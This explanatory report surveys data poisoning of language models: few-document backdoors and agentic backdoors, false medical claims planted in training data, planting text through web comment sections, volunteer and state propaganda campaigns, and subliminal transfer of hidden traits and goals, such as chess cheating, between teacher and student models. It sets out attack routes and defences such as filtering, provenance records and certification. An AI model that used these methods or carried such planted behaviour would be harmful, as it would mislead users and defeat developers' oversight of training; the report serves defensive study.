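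Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can make a model do. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a harder goal, making a model take a harmful action on a user's computer after several further stages of clean training. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed at all three model sizes tested, although the researchers ran each combination only once. It worked when they poisoned 0.1% of the training text, about 500,000 documents, and larger models were more vulnerable. In a single run with 2,500 documents, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

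The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the goal. It is unclear how much of the gap between 250 and 500,000 comes from the harder behaviour and how much from the later training it had to persist through. Souly and colleagues did not give their gibberish models such training.

They did try a version of it on the language-switching models, by training them to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But the test favoured the defender, because the researchers knew which bad behaviour to train against.

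Evidence is mixed on whether size protects a model at this stage. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* measured how far planted text shifted a model's preference between two named things, without any trigger. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest less than 15%, the reverse of the pattern for harmful actions.

The models were also modest in size. Their training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a 43-fold difference. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens, about 42 times the largest of those sets. The number of poisoned documents needed could stay nearly constant at that scale, but nobody has published an experiment that shows it.

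Finally, the researchers added the poison directly to the training sets. A real attacker cannot be sure that planted pages will survive collection and filtering, and Anthropic regards this as a bigger obstacle than the number of documents. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

### Damage to ordinary quality

The percentage of poison still matters for an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on varying shares of poison, larger than those in backdoor studies. They then compared how well each poisoned model and a matching clean one predicted clean text. They found that the damage roughly followed a power law,

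(perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the share of poison, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results.

Under standard smoothness assumptions, the exponent a should be 2. Training moves a model's parameters towards a point where error is at a minimum. A small share of poison shifts the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum, error rises with the square of that distance. Cutting the poison tenfold should therefore cut the damage a hundredfold. However, the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and the stage of training.

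Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare material in the data. They built a simplified mathematical model in which each feature of the data has its own set of examples. Plenty of clean examples dilute the poison, but if a feature has only a few, a single poisoned example can dominate it. In one case they worked out, cutting the poison a hundredfold cuts the damage a hundredfold when clean examples are plentiful but only tenfold when they are scarce.

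This theory does not refute the 250-document result, because Halder and colleagues did not measure whether a trigger worked. It may help explain that result, since an invented trigger is an extreme case of a rare feature, one with no clean examples. But this is an extrapolation, and the theory's link to real language models depends on assumptions that Halder and colleagues say still need to be established.

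Together, the two results mean that adding clean data probably protects a model's average quality but may do nothing against a backdoor.

### False medical claims

Poison can also work without a trigger, by teaching a model falsehoods that it repeats to anyone who asks. In a study that *Nature Medicine* published online in January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack on the Pile by adding AI-generated false medical text on selected topics. According to NYU Langone, where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm from the model's answers. A US health agency's summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), likewise concludes that a small amount of misinformation could produce models that endanger patients.

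One of the falsehoods was an invented study about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The team showed that an attacker could hide such an article in a web page's code, where visitors would never see it but a crawler might collect it.

A share of 0.001% is about six times the share of poison in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that would be 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,500 documents of the length they used. The same number may not be enough in a much larger set because a false claim about surgery, unlike an invented trigger, has to compete with true statements on the same subject, and a larger set will usually contain more of those.

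The standard public benchmarks for medical language models did not detect the poisoned models. This is probably because the benchmarks cover medicine broadly, so a model that gives dangerous answers on a few topics can still get a normal score. To detect the poisoning, a developer would need to test the topics the attacker had chosen.

The team had more success checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. In a simulation, this check caught 91.9% of harmful outputs. It works with any model and runs on ordinary consumer hardware.

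Sensitivity does not measure how often the check flags a correct answer, and doctors may start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. The check also needs a reliable graph of the subject, which may exist for drugs and diseases but not for most of what people ask chatbots. Where one exists, it makes sense to protect it carefully, because a curated database is much easier to review, sign and guard against unauthorised changes than a web crawl.

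### The odds of finding poison by reading

Developers often read a random sample of their data to check its quality. Suppose that 260 billion tokens make up 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and that 250 of them are poisoned. If someone reads m documents chosen at random, the chance that at least one is poisoned is almost exactly

1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^m.

| Documents read | Chance of meeting at least one poisoned document |
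|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9% |
| 720,000 | 50% |
| 3.1 million | 95% |

One person reading 720,000 documents at one minute each would need 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. The reader would also have to recognise the poison. Anyone would notice 400 tokens of gibberish, but even a doctor might miss a well-written false claim about a drug.

If attackers did need to poison 0.1% of the data instead, there would be 260,000 poisoned documents, and a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of them. The chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 22,000. Spot checks are therefore a good way to find common faults, such as a program that extracts text badly, but a very poor way to find a backdoor planted with only a few documents.

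Random spot checks are much more useful in fine-tuning than in pretraining. If 90 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, reading about 770 chosen at random gives an even chance of finding at least one. A small team could do that in a couple of days, and could read a dataset of 1,000 examples in full.

### Filters and records for each document

Software can examine all 260 million documents. If a filter wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, the developer can delete everything it flags and lose only 0.1% of the data. Missing poisoned documents is the bigger problem. If 100 poisoned documents are harmless, as they were in the gibberish experiment, the filter has to remove at least 150 of the 250, or 60%. If an attacker plants 2,500, it has to remove at least 96%.

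Gibberish is also unusually easy to filter. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, documents that described the trigger and its effect in ordinary prose worked better than imitation chat transcripts and gave filters less to detect. Anthropic still thinks defenders have some advantage, because the attacker must commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the finished model.

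Because so few poisoned documents are enough, records also have to be detailed. A summary might state that 80% of a training set came from web pages and 5% from books, but the 250 poisoned documents in the example above make up about 0.0001% of the total, too little to show up in such figures. To find them, investigators would need a record of each document's source, collection date and hash. These records need not be expensive to store. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for 260 million documents would fill about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

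Like the spam filter's log, such a record becomes useful only once someone has found the trigger or a single poisoned page. Investigators can then search the stored text for the trigger, trace each match to its source, and find out which other models trained on those documents. If the attacker spread the poison over 250 unrelated websites, the sources may have nothing obvious in common, and the investigation will depend on the text. The developer has to keep the text as well as the hashes, since investigators can't search hashes for a phrase.

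### Mathematical guarantees

Some researchers try to prove that a limited amount of poison cannot change a model's output. The best-known method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote. A poisoned example can corrupt only the model trained on it. In the worst case, each corrupted model moves its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The result is safe against k altered examples if the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes.

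Suppose a company divides its 1,000 training emails among 50 small spam filters, 20 to each. If 40 filters classify a message as spam and 10 as legitimate, spam leads by 30 votes. An attacker could not have reversed that result by altering 14 or fewer of the training emails, whichever ones they chose.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended this method to models that write text. It distinguishes a guarantee that poison cannot change any word of an answer from a guarantee that it cannot produce a particular harmful answer. The second is often more useful, since many changes of wording are harmless. The paper obtained guarantees of this second kind for models that call software tools, even if an attacker had modified up to 0.5% of the dataset. In practical tests, splitting the data also reduced the success rate of backdoor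 attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

These guarantees cover data from fine-tuning and other stages after pretraining. Running many models for every answer is slow, and the method would be far more expensive for pretraining. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need it to win by 501 votes, which requires at least 501 separately pretrained models that all agree. If the developer split 260 billion tokens among them, each model would learn from only about half a billion and would be much less capable.

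Other methods analyse the training of a single model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates limits on how far poisoned examples could push the model's parameters during training. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, note that such limits can become too loose to be useful. Their method finds the exact worst case, but so far only for small, linear models with one fixed starting point and order of the data.

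All of these guarantees assume a limit on how many examples the attacker could have altered. Access control can make that assumption realistic for fine-tuning data written by known contributors. For instance, if the system limits each contributor to 20 examples, two dishonest contributors can poison at most 40. No one can set such a limit for text from the open web, because anyone can publish as many pages as they like.

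## Poisoned comments and volunteer campaigns on the open web

Souly and colleagues put poison directly into the training sets, whereas an outsider's text must first get through crawling and curation. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI estimated how much planted text would get through. They focused on public comment sections, where outsiders can add text to other people's pages that crawlers already visit.

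The researchers posted no comments on real websites because that could have harmed the sites or their users. They checked that posting worked on their own test sites, then took saved pages from Common Crawl and replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words.

### A product of three probabilities

The researchers' method, HalfLife, breaks the route into training data into three steps and multiplies the chances of getting through each one:

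P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

They scanned 181,857 pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. Extraction software, which removes menus and other clutter to leave plain text, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that still contained one, 5.5% passed the filters. The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. To get 250 poisoned documents into a training set, the number that planted a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models, an attacker would have to try about 250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 192,000 pages.

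Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post far fewer comments than that. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. About 6,300 comments would be enough, and automated software could easily post that many.

Several things would make the attack harder in practice. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. An attacker who used only those would have to search more pages, over 800,000 in total, but would post the same number of comments. Spam filters and moderators would delete some comments before a crawler arrived. The saved pages had already been crawled, whereas an attacker can't know which pages the next crawl will include. The attacker would probably need well over 6,300 comments, but even ten times that number would not be unusual for a spam campaign.

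### What the filters remove

The 5.5% figure comes from the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset whose makers publish their tools. Each filter works on the pages that the previous one let through:

| Filter | What it removes | Share of pages that pass |
|---|---|---|
| General rules | Pages on blocked addresses, and pages with unsuitable lengths, odd word lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition | 28.8% |
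| Language | Pages that software rates as no more than 65% likely to be English, or that contain fewer than two very common English words | 40.4% |
| Quality | Pages whose quality score falls below a threshold set for their topic | 47.1% |

A further filter, for duplicate documents, made no difference to the result.

Together the filters remove more than 94% of the pages with planted comments, but they remove almost as many pages with ordinary comments. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages passed, and they concluded that the planted text did not significantly affect whether a page passed. The filters mostly discarded pages that were in another language or badly written, regardless of the comments.

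This happens because each filter scores a page as a whole, and a short comment hardly changes the score of a long article. In one test, OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 wrote a comment asserting that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing it scored almost 300 times the quality threshold for its topic. Having the model revise its comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, did not significantly improve the survival rate. An attacker would probably gain more by choosing better pages than by improving the comments.

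### Why advertisements fail

Poisoning training data through advertisements is harder than it seems. Anyone can pay to place text on thousands of websites, but most online advertisements are not part of the page that a crawler downloads. The page contains an empty slot and a short program, and when a visitor's browser runs the program, an automated auction decides what to show. Common Crawl saves the page without running such programs. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots in its files, of which 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

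Some crawlers do run the programs, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages again in an automated browser. Most slots now filled, but usually with a separate embedded page that browser security rules keep apart from the main one. Under 6% of the slots put any text on the main page. That text was Google's suggested search topics or stray code, and no advertiser had written any of it.

The result doesn't cover sponsored articles, which a publisher approves and adds to the page itself. A crawler can read those like any other article, but an attacker would have to persuade publishers one at a time.

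### Rewriting the data with another model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, the researchers planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Rewriting almost eliminated the gibberish, which survived in 1.2% of documents, and text designed to make a model repeat its instructions, which survived in 1.0%. Answers to harmful requests survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger that accompanied them survived in only 6.7%, so a backdoor would usually have lost the trigger it depends on. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, as expected, since a good paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

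Rewriting is therefore a good defence against the attack behind the 250-document figure. An attacker would need to get more than 20,000 gibberish documents to the rewriting stage for 250 to come out intact. Rewriting offers little protection against ordinary sentences that are false or biased.

### How far planted opinions shifted the models

Graf and colleagues then tested whether such sentences affect a model that trains on them. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text mixed with comments favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. After training, they compared pairs of sentences that were identical except that the two names were swapped, and recorded which sentence the model gave a higher probability. Models trained without poison gave a higher probability to the sentence favouring the attacker's choice 52–55%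 of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate, before and after fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
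| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

With 0.001% poison, the larger models shifted more before fine-tuning, probably because they trained on more text and so saw more poisoned comments. At about 50 tokens per comment, that share came to roughly 500 comments for the smallest model and 10,000 for the largest. By HalfLife's figures, getting 10,000 comments into the training set would require posting over 250,000. Fewer might work, since the researchers tested no lower share, but changing a model's opinion this way looks considerably harder than the figure of 6,300 comments suggests.

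After fine-tuning, the two largest models kept shifts of only one to three points, too small to mean much with only 20 test pairs for each rivalry. Many of the comments imitated a chat transcript, with labels that a filter could easily spot. Versions without the labels worked about as well before fine-tuning but had no measurable effect on the largest model afterwards.

These results are fairly reassuring about chatbots, which have always been fine-tuned, but less so about base models, which are released without fine-tuning and which other developers download and adapt.

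### Volunteers who poison on purpose

Two public campaigns to poison AI systems began in January 2026. One of them, Poison Fountain, encourages website owners to feed AI crawlers code that contains deliberate errors. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) repeats a report in The Register, a technology news site, that the group's members work for major US AI companies. On its website, the group agrees with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and says it wants to damage the technology. An anonymous member argued that regulation cannot stop a technology that people everywhere already have, and that only "weapons" are left. Others who sabotage crawlers have a narrower complaint, that AI companies took their writing or art without permission.

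One objection to the campaign is that it may harm people it doesn't target. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". Programmers who have never heard of the campaign could use the faulty code. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), notes that smaller developers rely more on public crawls and tend to filter them less rigorously. Poison aimed at the richest companies could therefore do more harm to their small competitors.

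No public evidence yet shows that Poison Fountain has changed a trained model. Landymore doubted that many websites would join and thought developers might easily filter the material out. Filtering may be harder than that, because the feed produces different errors each time and developers can't screen for a fixed text. But this variety probably also weakens the attack, because correct code far outnumbers an error that appears only once. The campaign would need an enormous amount of text to lower a model's general quality.

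The other campaign is a Reddit group, r/poisonai, whose members post absurd false news. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, calls it r/poison and says it has 46,000 followers. In one post, quoted in *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* (Tom's Guide), US regulators rule that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup. The group wants to show how readily AI systems present falsehoods as fact. This is closer to a public demonstration than to sabotage, but some of the jokes concern real people, and people who use search engines haven't agreed to take part.

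### Effects on live search answers

The group's best-known success came in June 2026, when Search Assist, an AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, told users that President Trump had died of rabies, a story members had invented. Gray writes that the language model had "absorbed" the story, a word that suggests the model had learned it in training.

The evidence points to live search instead. Many AI systems look up web pages when a user asks a question and summarise what they find, and this process doesn't change the model. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article from WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo then corrected the answer itself, although its AI tools use models from other companies (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*). If the story had been in a model's parameters, DuckDuckGo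 could have blocked the answer but not removed the story from the model.

People often confuse poisoned training data with false pages that chatbots find through live search. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who published a page naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Despite the title, that speed is a sign that the chatbots found the page through live search, because developers don't collect data, train a model and release it in a day.

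Governments also pay for pages that chatbots might find. A consultancy run by Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign adviser, has set up at least 11 websites favourable to Israel since signing a contract with the country in August 2025, according to Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) quotes the defence that such work only makes a client's facts easier for AI systems to retrieve. Companies do much the same for their products. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that whether to call it poisoning or a brand campaign depends on one's perspective.

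This defence is weaker when readers can't easily tell who wrote a text. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) describes the Hanover Institute, a website that published at least 100 unsigned reports in just over a week. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?* warns that such text becomes training data, where its source is lost. That could happen, but the column offers no evidence that it has happened to these reports.

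The longest-running dispute concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested the network was trying to influence chatbots rather than people. The group called this "LLM grooming". NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

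*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes that figure. It criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions, publishing too little of its method, and counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. Its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited Pravda sites, but only four of those used the sites to support a false claim. Almost all the citations came in reply to very specific questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers blame these gaps, which they call data voids, rather than successful manipulation.

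Their criticism of the 33% figure is persuasive, but the two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes huge numbers of articles will fill many gaps, whether or not it intends to. Because these chatbots were connected to search engines, neither study could show what the models had learned in training.

### Evidence from trained models

DFRLab looked for propaganda in AI training data. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The lab expects this to distort future models but couldn't test for it, because the training data for the large open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023.

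It could test older material by giving the model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the original text. The model completed a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article promoted a false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had saved it at least 17 times that year. The completion is good evidence that the article was in the training data, but it doesn't show that the model would repeat the story to someone who simply asked about laboratories in Ukraine.

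Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the text the lab tried. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, accidentally kept its articles out of Common Crawl. Its websites load articles with a program, as they would advertisements, so Common Crawl saved empty pages. Press releases on the same sites were plain text, and the model could recite some of them, including a company's phone number.

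The best evidence of a change in model outputs is in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with news articles that the Chinese state had written or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

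The researchers measured the effect by further pretraining Llama 2, an older 13-billion-parameter Meta model, on up to several thousand such articles. After 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, so the subject matter alone did not explain the change. However, Llama 2 had originally been trained on little Chinese text, which probably made it easier to influence than a model trained on much more.

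The behaviour of commercial models fits this result. Waight and colleagues report that human judges, who did not know which answer was which, found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Ordinary differences between Chinese and English writing could explain part of the gap, and the researchers accept that none of their studies is decisive alone.

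They compare the mechanism to data poisoning but think the influence so far has been unintentional, since the state wrote these articles for human readers. So in the clearest known case of propaganda changing trained models, nobody is known to have planted the text for that purpose. The case still shows governments what they might gain by planting text deliberately.

### Source, crawl date and filter decisions

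None of these people needed access to a developer's systems, so neither access controls on those systems nor a hash of the finished dataset would have kept their text out. To find that text, developers need to record each document's source, its crawl date, and why the filters kept it.

Source records have to identify the part of the page, not only the website, because a planted comment and the article above it share an address. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text so that developers can delete them or filter them more strictly, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Both measures would leave developers with less of the informal human writing they want. Blocking known propaganda sites would remove less of that writing but would miss copies on other sites. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from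 a known government or news site, because the text had spread so widely. The rabies story likewise reached DuckDuckGo's answer through a site outside Reddit, so blocking r/poisonai would not have stopped it.

Crawl dates let a developer compare copies of the same page and examine comments added since the previous crawl. Most new comments will be harmless, so this can only help decide what to check. Dates are more useful for tracking whole websites. A count of pages per site in each crawl would have shown the Pravda site growing a thousandfold in a year, long before anyone could test its effect on a model.

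The records outsiders most lack are those of filter decisions. Meta could determine whether its model trained on the Doppelgänger pages if it kept a list of what each filter removed. A developer who finds one planted comment could use records of filter decisions to find similar pages that passed the same rule by a similar margin. If another model has rewritten the data, the developer also needs the original page, because searching the training set for the attacker's exact words may find nothing.

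Access control can still help, but mostly on websites that AI developers don't run. Site owners can require accounts, limit how fast anyone posts and remove repetitive comments. WordPress, a popular system for running websites, appeared on 85% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues counted, so a change to its default settings could protect many sites at once. Site owners who use WordPress already have a reason to fight spam, but little reason to do more to help companies that copy their pages.

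## Hidden traits in data written by another model

Rewriting web pages with a language model destroys most planted gibberish, but it also means that model wrote the training text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) mentions other ways model-written text gets into training sets: developers generate datasets in bulk, refine models on those models' own outputs, and use web crawls that pick up more and more machine-written pages. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher.

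Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student model can acquire a trait from a teacher model's outputs even when those outputs never refer to the trait. Reading the outputs and removing anything unwanted can therefore fail as a safeguard.

### Owls in lists of numbers

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it to love owls. They asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded every reply that broke a strict format, so the data contained no words. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the owl prompt, on replies that passed the filter. According to Vo and colleagues, the filter removed 23–38% of the number data, and each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The researchers then asked the student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

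They compared the student with the original model and with a second student, fine-tuned on numbers the same model had written without the owl prompt. The second comparison matters more, because fine-tuning on any list of numbers might change a model's answers. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

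The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems. When researchers fine-tuned a teacher to give harmful answers, it passed on that tendency through numbers, even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

A filter might have missed some clue to the trait. The researchers read many examples themselves and asked language models to classify the data, but neither method reliably revealed the trait. Testing different student models gave better evidence against a missed clue. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected students built on GPT-4.1 nano but not students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained an ordinary hint about owls, Qwen2.5 should have been able to learn from it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved model.

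### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the teacher and student start with the same parameters, a single small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the data is about.

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose the model writes the number a + b, b is its preference for owls, and both parameters start at 0.

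1. A developer raises the teacher's b to 1. As a side effect, the teacher now writes 1 instead of 0.
2. The developer trains a student, which still has a = b = 0, to write 1 as well. Both parameters affect the number equally, so training raises each of them to 0.5.
3. The student now writes 1, and its preference for owls has risen to 0.5, although its training data contained only a number.

If the student started from a different model, one that outputs a − b, the same training would move a to 0.5 and b to −0.5, lowering its preference for owls.

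The general argument has the same form. Let d be the small change in parameters that produced the teacher, and let J be a matrix showing how strongly each parameter affects each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters in proportion to JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and d is proportional to

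d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²,

which is a square and so can't be negative. The student may move towards the teacher or sideways, but not away.

The theorem covers the direction of one small step, not how much a student changes over thousands of steps. It also doesn't directly apply to the owl experiment, where a prompt changed the teacher's behaviour but not its parameters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that such a prompt has much the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the prompt, its students acquired almost none of the trait. Models represent the same idea with different vectors, which would explain why the data affects one model and not another.

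### How far the effect depends on the set-up

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that it also occurs with full fine-tuning, given more data. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model prompted to love cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favourite 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest LoRA add-on did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

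The need for a shared starting model is also a matter of degree. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models that differ in known ways. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Runs that exceeded every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
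|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer therefore occurs between unrelated models, but it is usually tiny. Between copies of the same model, it can last for generations. Vo and colleagues trained three chains of ten students, each on numbers generated by the previous model. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% for the first teacher to 55.6% for its student and 21.1% for the tenth student. They chose two of the chains because unusually many of the first teacher's replies passed the filter, so the trait might fade faster in a typical chain.

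### From accident to attack

Subliminal learning can happen without anyone intending it, so it isn't data poisoning in itself. A company that trains its next model on text from its current one could pass on a fault it doesn't know about. The two models would often share a starting point, and the effect is strongest when they do. Oskar Hollinsworth, an engineer at the safety research group FAR.AI who reviewed the study for *Nature*, expects accidents to be more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. In Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, he also describes a deliberate version, in which someone gives a model a hidden goal and publishes useful training data that the model wrote. If others fine-tuned the same base model on that data, their models could acquire the goal.

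A model's fondness for owls would be of little use to an attacker, but *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complicated traits. The researchers trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names. In another test, a teacher that cheated at computer chess produced students that tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both tests, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the most likely tokens, which an ordinary text dataset doesn't include. The French trigger also partly transferred through text alone, but that test used 4.5 million sequences.

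An attacker who doesn't know the victim's base model needs data that can pass a trait from one model family to another. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes such data, made up of short answers to everyday instructions. The teacher's prompt favoured a subject such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, and filters removed every answer in which they detected it. When asked for their favourites, students from other families named Reagan in 74% (Llama 3.1) and 96% (Qwen3) of answers, while students trained on clean data never did. The Catholicism data was less effective on Qwen3, where it worked on only 12% of answers.

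### What filters and paraphrasing leave behind

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data, and none stopped the attack consistently. One defence, a language model given the attack method and target, flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Having another model paraphrase every answer helped more than the paper's phrase "marginal reductions" suggests. It cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24% in GPT-4.1 mini, but only from 80% to 60% in GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 mini's mentions of the United Kingdom increased after paraphrasing.

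Paraphrasing can also introduce a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano, prompted to love dolphins, paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. Student models trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than those trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, dolphins and eagles. Developers who use a model to clean their data should therefore choose and record that model as carefully as any other source.

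The attack that works across model families probably relies on faint traces of meaning. In the data favouring the United Kingdom, one answer listed "bin liners" among things people forget for a party, where an American would write "trash bags". The informed filter caught that example, but many weaker examples could add up across a dataset. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found that people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the data. The claim that reading can't reveal a hidden trait is therefore well supported for number sequences passed between copies of one model, but too strong for prose that affects many models.

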